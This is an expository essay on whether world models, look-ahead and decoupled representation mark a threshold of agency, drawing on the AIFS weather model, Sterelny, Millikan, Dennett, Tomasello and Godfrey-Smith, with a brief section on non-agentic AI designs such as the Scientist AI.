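# Whether world models and offline simulation mark a threshold of agency

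## World models, offline simulation and the three claims about agency

A *world model* is an internal structure for predicting how the world will change, including under different actions. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that a creature takes the key step towards agency when it can use such a model to try out actions internally before performing them. Others hold that a system can model the world in great detail and simulate its future without having any goals. A weather model, for example, simulates the atmosphere days ahead but has no goals. Conversely, a thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature without simulating anything.

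The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned weather model called AIFS four times a day. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version was trained. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, and outputs the state six hours from now. Training reduces the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the recorded weather. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each forecast back in as input. A later phase of training made the network forecast from its own predictions, over one step at first and eventually over twelve, or 72 hours. The current version, in service since May 2026, forecasts 15 days ahead, in sixty steps. The error measure weights some quantities more heavily than others (the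 upper atmosphere counts for less), but it doesn't reward predicting one kind of weather over another, so a forecast of a ruinous storm scores well if the storm arrives.

The thermostat is the opposite. It turns on the heat when the temperature drops below a set point. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses it as a limiting case of what he calls an intentional system, meaning anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He points out in *True Believers* that the same control mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat has no concept of heat, let alone a model of what the room will be like in an hour.

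### Agents and goals

An *agent*, in the thin sense that both sides can start from, is a system that selects its behaviour because of the consequences. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass needed no water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off.

How much more agency requires is part of the dispute. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require much more. On their account, an agent must build a world model, use it to work out what each available action would probably lead to, and then reliably carry out the best one. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, base agency on three properties that each come in degrees: the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and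 its intelligence. A demanding definition has a drawback. Philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model case, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms. The thin definition leaves open whether a thermostat is an agent, as it should at this stage.

A *goal* is a state or standard that makes a system favour some outcomes over others and adjust its behaviour accordingly. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's current state and its goal controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement is not directed towards any final condition. On this account a goal requires no foresight. An amoeba that follows a source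 of stimulation has a goal, although there is no evidence that it extrapolates the source's path. Establishing whether a given system has a goal is harder than the definition suggests, and researchers have proposed several tests.

### Two meanings of "world model"

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the meaning of *world model* as "surprisingly ambiguous". This is partly because research communities adopted the term for different purposes. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, note that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its video looks, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judges it by whether an agent performs better with it.

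For questions about agency, a different ambiguity does more damage. Writers use "world model" both for a record of how things stand now and for a model of how things change. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) keeps these apart as *state* and *dynamics*. The state S<sub>t</sub> represents the environment at time t. The dynamics are a function f that takes the state and an action A<sub>t</sub> and returns the next state:

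S<sub>t+1</sub> = f(S<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>)

Weather forecasting separates estimating the present from predicting what follows. The page on ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System*, its older physics-based system, describes a first stage that combines the latest observations with a recent forecast to produce the best available estimate of the present, known as the analysis. A numerical model of the Earth system then starts from the analysis and computes what is likely to follow. The analysis does not predict anything by itself. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner that remembers which parts of the floor it has covered has a useful record but cannot work out what would happen if it turned left.

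Zhu's definition covers both, since it includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The definition at the start of this section is narrower because it requires dynamics. The distinction also does not match the philosopher Kim Sterelny's notion of a *decoupled representation*, an internal state that tracks the world but does not have the function of controlling one particular behaviour. A creature could have a rich decoupled record of its surroundings and still be unable to use it to simulate how they would change.

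Zhu divides models of dynamics into passive models, which learn how observations tend to follow one another, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. AIFS is passive because it has no input for an action, so it meets only half of the definition, although a forecaster can still pose "what if" questions by changing the starting state. Chu and colleagues accept changed premises as well as changed actions, and they count a weather emulator as a possible world model in the full sense, though a stricter reader could reject that classification.

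World models also differ in whether they can be run. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model *explicit* if it contains a transition function that the system can query to generate future states. In an *implicit* model, the predictive structure is part of the system's learned representations or habits of action. It shapes what the system does but does not support direct simulation.

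### From simulation to planning

*Offline simulation* is running a world model forward without acting and without current sensory input driving it. AIFS does this once its own forecasts replace the observed atmosphere as input. Prediction alone is a weaker achievement. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a cat that runs towards the place where a mouse is about to be. The cat extrapolates, but it can see the mouse throughout, and the example doesn't require it to imagine a chase independently of its senses.

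Running a model for many steps is also harder than running it for one, because small errors compound. Chu and colleagues therefore reserve the word "simulator" for models whose forecasts stay usable over long horizons, change sensibly when someone changes an action or a premise, and respect the laws of the domain. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For instance, it might generate a coherent future that stays the same whatever the agent does, which would be useless for choosing between actions.

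*Look-ahead* is offline simulation of future states that affects the system's current output. AIFS meets this modest requirement because its forecast for the tenth day depends on its simulation of the ninth.

*Planning* is look-ahead plus evaluation and choice: a system uses a model to simulate outcomes, evaluates them, and on that basis chooses an action to take in the world. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) describes planning in robotics. A world model predicts the outcomes of candidate actions before the robot executes any of them, and a planner evaluates how much closer each action would bring the robot to its goal.

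Adlam and colleagues work through an everyday case. Someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The model includes the weather forecast and the bus timetable. The simulation takes a copy of that model for each option and plays the option out. For the evaluation, each possible outcome j of an action i receives a probability p and a utility U, a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of the action is

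E<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup> U<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup>

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise from walking is worth +5. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. If the bus has a higher expected utility, the person takes the bus. Adlam and colleagues grant that nobody deliberates with this precision, but the calculation shows that the forecast supplies the probability of rain and not the value of getting wet.

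Few systems have all four parts. The vacuum cleaner and taxi examples below come from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook classification, which Adlam and colleagues discuss.

| System | Model of how states change | Simulation | Evaluation | Choice that reaches the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Yes | Yes | No | No; it outputs the forecast it computes |
| Thermostat | No | No | Only of the present temperature | Yes |
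| Robot vacuum that remembers where it has been | No; a record only | No | No; it follows fixed rules | Yes |
| Robot taxi comparing routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chu and colleagues put the boundary between the second and third columns of parts. A world model is descriptive because it approximates how states evolve, while a planner is normative because it uses those predictions to pick actions that optimise an objective. Keeping the two separate helps engineers tell whether a robot failed because it predicted wrongly or because it pursued the wrong objective. It also lets them reuse one model with several planners.

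The parts need not all belong to one machine, either. AIFS forecasts wind speed at 100 metres because the renewable-energy industry needs it. When a wind-farm operator reads the forecast and reschedules maintenance, the model supplies the prediction and the operator supplies the evaluation and the choice.

### Three claims about look-ahead

The statement that look-ahead marks a threshold of agency can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

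The *necessity claim* is that agency requires look-ahead. Adlam and colleagues adopt a clear version of it, requiring an agent to model the world and compare the consequences of its options. A thermostat is not a counterexample, because they count it as an agent only in a looser sense and do not claim that theirs is the single correct concept. Stronger evidence against them would be a system that adjusts flexibly to new goals and circumstances, much as people do, without running a simulation. Behaviour alone could hardly establish that no simulation was running. Adlam and colleagues argue that a stored table of responses would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals, so success across many situations suggests a richer internal process.

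However, finding a world model inside a capable agent would not prove the necessity claim. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must learn an accurate predictive model of its surroundings to do well enough across a wide variety of simple goal-directed tasks, but it leaves open whether the agent ever runs that model forward before acting.

The *sufficiency claim* is that look-ahead is enough for agency. A single clear counterexample would refute it, namely a system whose outputs depend on simulated futures but which favours none of them. The weather model AIFS is the obvious candidate. Fornasiere and colleagues give a similar but idealised example of prediction without preference, a simulator built on the laws of nature. A defender of the claim can narrow it to systems whose simulated futures include their own possible actions. AIFS would then no longer be a counterexample.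 A counterexample to the narrower claim would be a system that predicts the effects of its own outputs and still has no preference among them, which is much harder to find or recognise.

The *largest-step claim* is that no other single step adds as much agency as look-ahead does. Testing it requires a list of steps and a way to measure how much agency each adds. In Dennett's well-known list, which MacDermott and colleagues recount, Darwinian creatures adapt by evolution, Skinnerian ones by experience, Popperian ones by planning and Gregorian ones by learning from others. On this list, the claim is that the Popperian step adds the most agency. It would be false if learning from others, or acquiring a goal in the first place, added as much.

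The case for a threshold is weakest on measurement. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish eight dimensions of agency, including the number of options open to a system, its influence, how quickly it adapts, its coherence over time and its tendency to preserve itself. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more coherent than humans but has far fewer options. If look-ahead greatly improves adaptation but does little for self-preservation, how much it increases agency depends on how one weighs the two.

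One can accept the largest-step claim and reject the other two. Simple agents might exist without look-ahead, and a weather model might have look-ahead without being an agent. Adding look-ahead to an animal that already has goals could still change its life more than any other addition would.

### A line or a slope

"Threshold" can mean either a sharp line between no agency and some agency, or a range on a graded scale where a small increase in some capacity brings a large increase in agency. Fornasiere et al. and MacDermott et al. both treat agency as a matter of degree, which favours the second reading, although a graded quantity can still be zero up to a definite point and rise from there.

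If agency is graded, the necessity claim weakens to something like "very little agency without look-ahead", and a thermostat with a trace of agency is no longer a counterexample. Look-ahead also comes in degrees. AIFS trained first on single steps, then on up to twelve, and now runs for sixty in use. Anyone who wants a sharp line has to say where in such a range it falls, or explain why the first simulated step is the one that counts.

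### The stake for AI design

Some researchers hope to build powerful AI that is not an agent. LawZero, a non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing one such system, called the Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues, who work on it, follow the design principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it. They want the system to be highly intelligent, with few ways to act and as little goal-directedness as possible. One of its intended uses is to check other AI systems by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm.

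That job requires the system to model the consequences of actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore distinguish between honestly predicting those consequences and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They propose to achieve the first and avoid the second. The wider idea of an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, relies on the same distinction. If modelling the world and running the model forward are enough to make a system an agent, the distinction fails, and an AI built only to model the world is not a safe tool.

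## Representations that are not tied to one action

To compare two actions before taking either, a creature needs information that it can use for both. Much of what animals register about the world is tied to one action. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Kim Sterelny's theory, gives the example of ants that detect oleic acid, a chemical that decaying corpses give off, and invariably carry the corpse out of the nest. The ants have no state that represents the corpse and leaves open what to do about it.

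In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny explains how evolution could lead from states like the ant's to states that resemble beliefs. In *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Spurrett retraces the argument and accepts much of it, but rejects Sterelny's separate account of preferences.

### From one cue to many responses

The simplest arrangement is a *detection system*, which links one cue to one response. In Sterelny's example, hairs at a cockroach's rear register moving air, such as the gust from a striking toad, and the cockroach runs. Without a gust, the sight, sound or smell of a toad does not make it run. Such a system takes few resources to build and operate. It may be an idealisation, since Spurrett notes that some of Sterelny's own examples are more flexible than the definition allows.

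An animal that relies on one cue is easy to fool. Some fireflies find mates by approaching the flash pattern of their species, and predators imitate the flashes to lure them. Ants recognise intruders by the absence of certain chemical signals, so parasitic beetles that mimic the signals can live among them and beg for food.

Whether one cue is enough depends on the environment. Sterelny calls an environment *informationally transparent* when the cues an animal can detect correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. In a *translucent* environment the correspondence is complicated, because things that matter in the same way may look different from each other, or look like things that matter in other ways. In a *hostile* environment, other organisms create the confusion because they gain from it, as the firefly's predator does.

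In translucent and hostile environments, relying on a single cue leads to more mistakes, so natural selection can favour better discrimination. Sterelny predicts this only when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of the extra machinery and the means to build it are available. Fireflies, for example, are still fooled by the flashes even though their environment is hostile.

One improvement is *robust tracking*, in which an animal combines several cues. To tell their own eggs from those that cuckoos lay in their nests, reed warblers use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. A cuckoo's egg that matches only in colour may not deceive them. Reed warblers have much better information than the cockroach, but they still use it for only one decision, whether to reject the egg.

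The other improvement is *response breadth*, the capacity to respond to the same thing in more than one way. An animal that has noticed a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on while watching more closely, perhaps depending on its own condition.

Sterelny calls a representation decoupled when an animal tracks a feature of the world through several cues and can use the result in many behaviours, none of which is the representation's specific function. He describes true beliefs as a "fuel for success" because they help an animal in many actions. A single cue could in principle guide many behaviours, but he thinks this is unlikely to evolve because one cue is too unreliable.

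Sterelny also writes that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response", which would make response breadth the only ingredient. *Decoupled Representation* objects with two imagined animals. One chooses among many responses but relies entirely on immediate, specialised cues, so it has breadth without decoupling. The other uses long-term memory and general knowledge to settle a single yes-or-no question, so it has decoupling without much breadth. If this objection is right, a wide range of responses is good evidence of decoupling but is not the same thing.

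### Pushmi-pullyu representations

The ant's response to a corpse belongs to the class that the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) called *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her paper of that name begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be a shopping list or an inventory. A shopping list is *directive*, because the world is supposed to come to fit it, so if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. An inventory is *descriptive*, because it is supposed to fit the world, so if it doesn't match, the mistake is in the list.

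A *pushmi-pullyu representation* both describes a situation and directs an action. A hen's food call, for example, means both that there is food here and that her chicks should come, and the chicks come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to this action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do. Where the hen finds food determines where the chicks go.

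A honeybee's dance directs other bees to nectar, and Millikan cites evidence that it does so by causing them to mark the nectar's location on an inner map of their surroundings. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar and collect it, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation too, even though a map seems like general-purpose knowledge. The amount of detail in an animal's record of the world therefore doesn't determine whether the record is decoupled.

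Millikan regards pushmi-pullyu representations as more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, not as a combination of the two. A pure description has no use until the animal combines it with a goal, which takes at least a simple form of practical inference. On this view, an animal can't acquire pure descriptions first and separate goals much later, because the descriptions would be useless until then.

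Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, credits Sterelny as the first to distinguish clearly between decoupled representations and those whose function is to control particular behaviours. This seems generous, as Millikan had made much the same distinction eight years earlier. Sterelny added an account of the conditions under which animals would evolve decoupled representations.

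In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga questions whether the line is stable. He examines theories like Millikan's, which derive what a state represents from its biological function. He argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, these theories imply that all representations are, including beliefs. That would be a serious problem for the theories, but a less serious one for the contrast between the hen's call and a belief, because we can ask whether a state needs a separate goal to affect behaviour without first settling how states get their content.

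### What an animal wants

Sterelny's first example of response breadth is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle. Depending on the circumstances, the monkey hides, prepares to fight or just becomes more alert. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) discusses a difficulty that Sterelny himself mentions, crediting Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Instead of one representation with three responses, the monkey may have three separate, more detailed representations, for an eagle close by, at middle distance and far away. Each representation would then still be tied to one action, and the monkey would just have sharper perception than we first supposed.

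Sterelny replies that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to one response. Papineau grants this but prefers to call a representation decoupled when it leads to different behaviour in combination with different *motivational states*, meaning states whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as food or warmth. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree might rest in the shade if it is hot and climb up to eat if it is hungry. More detail about the eagle might determine what the monkey does, but however much detail is added about the tree, what this animal does also depends on what it wants.

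An animal that goes to a tree for shade when it is hot and for fruit when it is hungry may still fail this test, because it may be responding separately to the shadow and the fruit, with no shared representation of the tree. Frogs seem to work this way. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact.

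Learning doesn't guarantee decoupling either. In stimulus-response conditioning, an animal learns to associate a stimulus with a behaviour without registering what the behaviour is good for. An animal rewarded with food for pressing a lever when a bell rings will press whenever it hears the bell, hungry or not. In response-outcome conditioning, it also learns which outcome the behaviour produces, so it presses only when it wants food. Papineau imagines a rat that responds to the bell by pressing a lever when it is hungry and pulling a chain when it is thirsty. The rat's representation of the bell is decoupled, although it relies on a single cue.

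Papineau points out that a stimulus-response learner could still pass Sterelny's test. It could learn to do one thing when it sees a distant fruit tree and another when it sees one nearby. Response breadth on its own is therefore weak evidence that an animal separates what it knows from what it wants.

### How early decoupling appears

Sterelny suspects that decoupled representations may have evolved as late as the great apes, when they began to keep track of one another's mental states. Many animals know their way around or learn what causes what, but he finds no clear evidence that they use this knowledge for a broad range of behaviours. Papineau expects decoupling to be much more widespread. He adds that Sterelny can hardly exclude rats, since Sterelny's own explanation of some rat-learning experiments assumes that rats can undergo response-outcome conditioning.

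Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, dates decoupled representation much earlier still. He argues that, properly understood, it is found in almost all multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition of it fails to capture belief. Walmsley (2022), in a thesis defending Sterelny, summarises the first point as the claim that Sterelny's most complex control system evolved as early as the nervous system.

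The definition could reach this far because a nervous system can combine signals from several senses, which makes robust tracking possible, and can send the result to many muscles, which makes response breadth possible. Neither requires anything like a belief. Papineau's stimulus-response learner also supports the second objection, because it has several responses to one kind of object but does not grasp what any of them achieves.

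Walmsley replies that Sterelny's account needs no major revision, but concedes that it gives few details about how simple control gradually becomes complex control. Part of the disagreement may be about degree. Sterelny's phrase was "very broad-banded", and a worm with three uses for a signal has far fewer than a person with an indefinite number of uses for a fact. But if the difference is one of degree, decoupling is a poor candidate for a sharp threshold, because the theory doesn't specify how broad is broad enough.

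Christensen suggests changes to the approach but does not reject all of it. Two years earlier, in *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility* (2008), he had looked to models to explain the origin of flexible cognition. That position is closer to the view that look-ahead is the important step, since a model can support predictions about actions an animal has never tried.

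### Errors and reliability

Sterelny also claims that a system that serves one behaviour need not be very accurate if its mistakes do little harm. The eyeblink reflex, Millikan's example, is useful even though it may fire needlessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Sterelny conjectures that once a representation informs many behaviours, selection should favour mechanisms that are more reliable overall, because there is no longer a general reason to prefer false alarms to misses or the reverse. Similarly, a flood siren should sound too often rather than too seldom, but a general weather forecast should not exaggerate the rain, because its users differ in which mistakes harm them most.

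*Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (2017) tests both halves of the claim with a simple model. A predator is present with probability p. A correct response has a fitness payoff of 1, a needless escape 0.5 and a missed predator 0.1. If an animal misses a fraction m of predators and raises false alarms on a fraction f of the occasions when there is none, its expected fitness is

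W = 1 − 0.9pm − 0.5(1 − p)f

The paper compares two detectors, which one might call calm and jumpy.

| Detector | Misses (m) | False alarms (f) | W if p = 0.5 | W if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 5% | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Jumpy | 5% | 10% | 0.953 | 0.950 |

When predators are common, the jumpy detector does better, as one would expect given that its errors do little harm. When predators are rare, the calm detector does better, even though each error does as much harm as before. The paper therefore accuses Sterelny of the base-rate fallacy, which is to ignore how common something is when reasoning about errors. The correction is sound but modest, because Sterelny wrote only that selection "can" favour the less accurate mechanism if its errors do little harm, which is sometimes true.

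Alarms are also less likely to be right when predators are rare. If an animal has the calm detector's error rates and a predator is present on one occasion in a hundred, about five out of six of its escapes are needless.

In the model, an animal with decoupled states responds to background information as well as to what it has detected. Let a be the probability that the animal takes evasive action when it registers a predator, and b the probability that it does so when it registers none. Each unit of improvement in spotting predators adds 0.9p(a − b) to fitness. Greater accuracy therefore increases fitness as long as a is greater than b, which supports Sterelny. If the animal is equally likely to take evasive action whether or not it registers a predator, a equals b and greater accuracy adds nothing to fitness.

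The same expression creates a problem for the contrast Sterelny wanted to draw. When detection automatically triggers one response, a − b is 1. When the link is looser, a − b is less than 1, so the pressure for accuracy is weaker rather than stronger. But the model leaves out the main reason for having a looser link. Its payoffs depend on whether a predator is present and what the animal does, but not on the background information, so letting that information influence behaviour has the same effect as adding noise. A monkey that hides from a near eagle but only watches a distant one is varying its behaviour usefully, because different responses work best in different circumstances. The result shows that accuracy loses value when behaviour varies to no purpose, but it leaves Sterelny's conjecture about useful variation largely untested.

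"Reliable" also needs a rule for weighing two kinds of error, since the calm detector has fewer false alarms and the jumpy one has fewer misses. Under a rule that gives misses absolute priority over false alarms, the paper finds a case in which selection favours the mechanism that counts as less reliable.

### What the information is for

*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) lists six senses in which philosophers use "decoupled", and look-ahead needs more than the one that Sterelny emphasises. In the sense Ward chiefly attributes to Sterelny, the action can vary while the stimulus stays the same. In another, an animal can be in the same internal state when the stimulus varies or is missing, as when a person thinks about a bagel with no bagel in sight. The two senses are easy to confuse, and *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* lists Sterelny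 among those who require independence from specific stimuli. Robust tracking does supply some of that independence, since a warbler can recognise a cuckoo's egg by different cues. But a monkey could have a dozen responses to eagles and still be unable to represent one that it can't currently see or hear, in which case it could not simulate an eagle's arrival offline.

Decoupling supplies information that can serve many actions, including actions the animal has not yet needed. Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. The belief has to be true to serve either purpose well, but how the person uses it depends on what they want or are trying to find out.

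Papineau defines decoupled representations as those that combine with different motivational states, so a system with no motivational states can't have any, however much it registers about the world. By this definition, the weather model AIFS would have no decoupled representations. It does not do well on Sterelny's test of response breadth either, since it uses its estimate of the atmosphere only to compute a forecast.

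A representation that isn't tied to one behaviour can still be directed at a particular outcome. Ward describes someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner and might go to the grocery store, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Like a belief about where the ingredient is, the intention isn't tied to any one of these behaviours. But the intention only prompts ways of getting the ingredient, while the belief would be just as useful to someone who wanted to avoid it.

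## The argument that look-ahead is the decisive step

Information that can serve many actions is most useful to a creature that can compare those actions before performing any of them. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested how a brain might do this. In his account of reasoning, a person translates an external process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the world. An engineer who reasons this way can tell whether a bridge design will hold a train without building and testing a series of bridges.

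Craik thought some machines already did the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. Craik called the device a model because it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter, even though it looks nothing like one. He proposed that patterns of activity in the nervous system model external events in this sense.

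Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. He expected it to handle emergencies more fully, safely and competently. This is a claim about degree, and he did not say that an organism without a model is not an agent. He also thought that other animals have a more limited form of this ability, since they can represent danger before it comes. The tide predictor he discusses, like the weather model AIFS, simulates the future without having any goals.

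### Dennett's tower

Dennett gave the idea an evolutionary setting, first in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) and then in *Kinds of Minds*. He arranged his Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian creatures as the floors of a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". On the ground floor, mutation and recombination generate different Darwinian creatures, and the environment eliminates the poor designs. A Skinnerian creature also generates different actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards, while a Popperian creature tests actions internally. Dennett named Popperian creatures after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that internal testing "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures take tools, above all words, from others.

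The internal test is only as good as the information behind it. Dennett points out that an animal that chose its moves by flipping a coin would gain nothing over blind trial and error. But the information need not take the form of a miniature world that copies the properties of the real one. Pilots can learn to handle emergencies in a flight simulator, but Dennett thinks teaching them from a book would be "equally Popperian", though perhaps less powerful.

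### The argument in steps

Dennett presents the floors of his tower as advances in cognitive power, not as stages of agency, so the claim that agency begins on the Popperian floor needs a further argument. The best version of that argument is as follows.

1. Agency is control of behaviour by its expected results.
2. Expected results can control behaviour only in a creature that represents them before it acts. In all other creatures, past results do the work, whether the creature's own or its ancestors'.
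3. To represent the results of an action before performing it is to look ahead.
4. Therefore, agency proper begins with look-ahead.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. But it supports only the necessity claim, not the sufficiency or largest-step claims.

### Control by expected results

Defining agency by expected results is attractive because animals sometimes only seem to aim at something. Dennett recounts an experiment by Wilsson (1974) on beavers, which hate the sound of running water. When Wilsson played recordings of it, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Beavers behave like this because it helped their ancestors maintain dams, but an expectation of a watertight dam could not have guided these beavers.

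The case is less clear than it looks, because the beavers may have been trying to stop the noise. If so, they were sensitive to a result, though not the one a human dam-builder would have in mind. They could also have pursued quiet without expecting anything, by adding mud for as long as they heard water.

Trial-and-error learning raises a more general doubt about the argument. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes an animal that first presses a lever at random and later presses it because pressing has had good effects. This animal selects its behaviour because of the consequences, so it meets the thin definition of an agent. Adding the word "expected" to the definition excludes the animal by definition, so a defender of the argument needs an independent reason to add it.

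One possible reason is that look-ahead helps an animal cope when circumstances change. If a flood cuts off the path to a feeding place, a Skinnerian creature finds out by walking there. An animal that anticipates results could see the flood from a hill and take another route. This advantage shows that control by expected results is better than control by past results, but not that control by past results falls short of agency.

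### Tomasello's stages

The second premise omits feedback as a source of control, allowing only for past results and expected ones. The emptywheel blog post *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* describes a video of a pet lizard hunting crickets. The lizard sees a cricket, takes a few steps, pauses and charges. When it misses another cricket, it chases it in short bursts until it catches it. The lizard's next move depends on where the cricket is now, so present results can guide it even if it forecasts nothing.

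The psychologist Michael Tomasello bases his whole account of agency on feedback. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (Tomasello, 2024) distinguishes several forms of agency, in the order they appeared on the evolutionary line to humans.

| Form of agency | First appeared in | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Deciding whether or not to perform an action in pursuit of a goal |
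| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | Simulating several actions and choosing between them |
| Metacognitive, or rational | Early great apes | Chimpanzees | Reviewing a decision in the light of new information |
| Shared | Early humans | Humans | Pursuing goals together and holding one another to norms |

Tomasello holds that agency came before look-ahead. In his view, lizards have goals and make decisions, but only *go/no-go* decisions about one action at a time. Squirrels have an additional level of control, the "executive tier", which lets them imagine two actions and their likely outcomes, choose one and suppress the other. He calls these forms of organisation "qualitatively distinct" in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), although he expects that evolution led gradually from one to the next.

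Tomasello finds the same order in human infants. An eight-month-old who sees someone hide a toy under a cloth quickly removes the cloth and takes the toy. With two cloths, infants of this age who have found the toy under cloth A often look there again, even after watching someone put it under cloth B. They reliably search under the right cloth only from about 11 months. Younger infants also reach straight for a toy behind a transparent barrier and bang into it, even after several failures. He concludes that infants under about nine months do not compare alternatives. If he is right and agency requires comparing simulated actions, an eight-month-old who uncovers a toy and takes it is not an agent, which is hard to accept.

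But these experiments test whether infants compare two actions, not whether they anticipate the result of one. An infant who removes a cloth may well expect to find the toy, and a lizard deciding whether to charge might briefly anticipate the catch. Someone who holds that agency requires look-ahead could accept Tomasello's evidence and reply that go/no-go decisions already involve a little look-ahead.

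The evidence that squirrels simulate their options is also indirect. In Tomasello's example, a squirrel sees a nut on a lower branch and could either jump down or go back to the trunk and run down. It looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then back at the nut. Tomasello takes this as a sign that the squirrel is considering both routes, but it could just be gathering the visual information it needs to move. Recordings from the brains of rats provide a more direct test.

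### Representing a result without simulating it

A creature can represent a result before acting without looking ahead, because it may represent the result as an aim rather than a forecast. In an interview on the Mindscape podcast, Tomasello calls a thermostat's setting its goal. The setting specifies a result in advance, but the thermostat doesn't forecast what the heating will do.

An animal can also forecast an outcome without simulating anything. Papineau's rat has learned that pressing a lever brings food, and it could retrieve that fact when it is hungry. If a defender calls this retrieval a one-step simulation, then any animal capable of response-outcome learning has look-ahead, and the advance over ordinary trial-and-error learning is small.

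Dennett's standard for Popperian creatures is looser still. In *Kinds of Minds* he includes mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates, because they use general information about their surroundings to sort their options before acting. Bodily reactions can do this sorting, without the creature having to work out what would happen next. A baby who has never fallen hangs back from a sheet of glass over a drop. A rat that vomits because of an injection later avoids the food it ate just beforehand.

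Godfrey-Smith objects that this criterion is too easy to meet. If any use of experience to filter an animal's first attempts is enough, then classical conditioning is enough too. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Even an animal that couldn't tell good outcomes from bad could learn this way. Researchers have demonstrated classical conditioning in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and have reported it in a sea anemone.

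An animal that has only classical conditioning could learn that food follows whenever the lever goes down. It could then prepare to eat, but this knowledge would give it no reason to press the lever. Godfrey-Smith argues that a Popperian creature needs something that assesses the consequences of its possible actions, because otherwise the process is not an internal version of generate and test. By his standard, humans are Popperian, and some other mammals and birds might be, but it is unclear whether any non-human animals are.

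In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett called his four kinds of creature "cartoons or caricatures" and admitted that he had said too little about how Skinnerian creatures could evolve into Popperian ones. He suggested that "rudimentary" Popperian creatures rank their options by the immediate feelings each one arouses. A rat's aversion to food it ate before getting sick is an extreme case. Dennett called this aversion a "cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", and an experimenter can easily trick the rat into avoiding harmless food.

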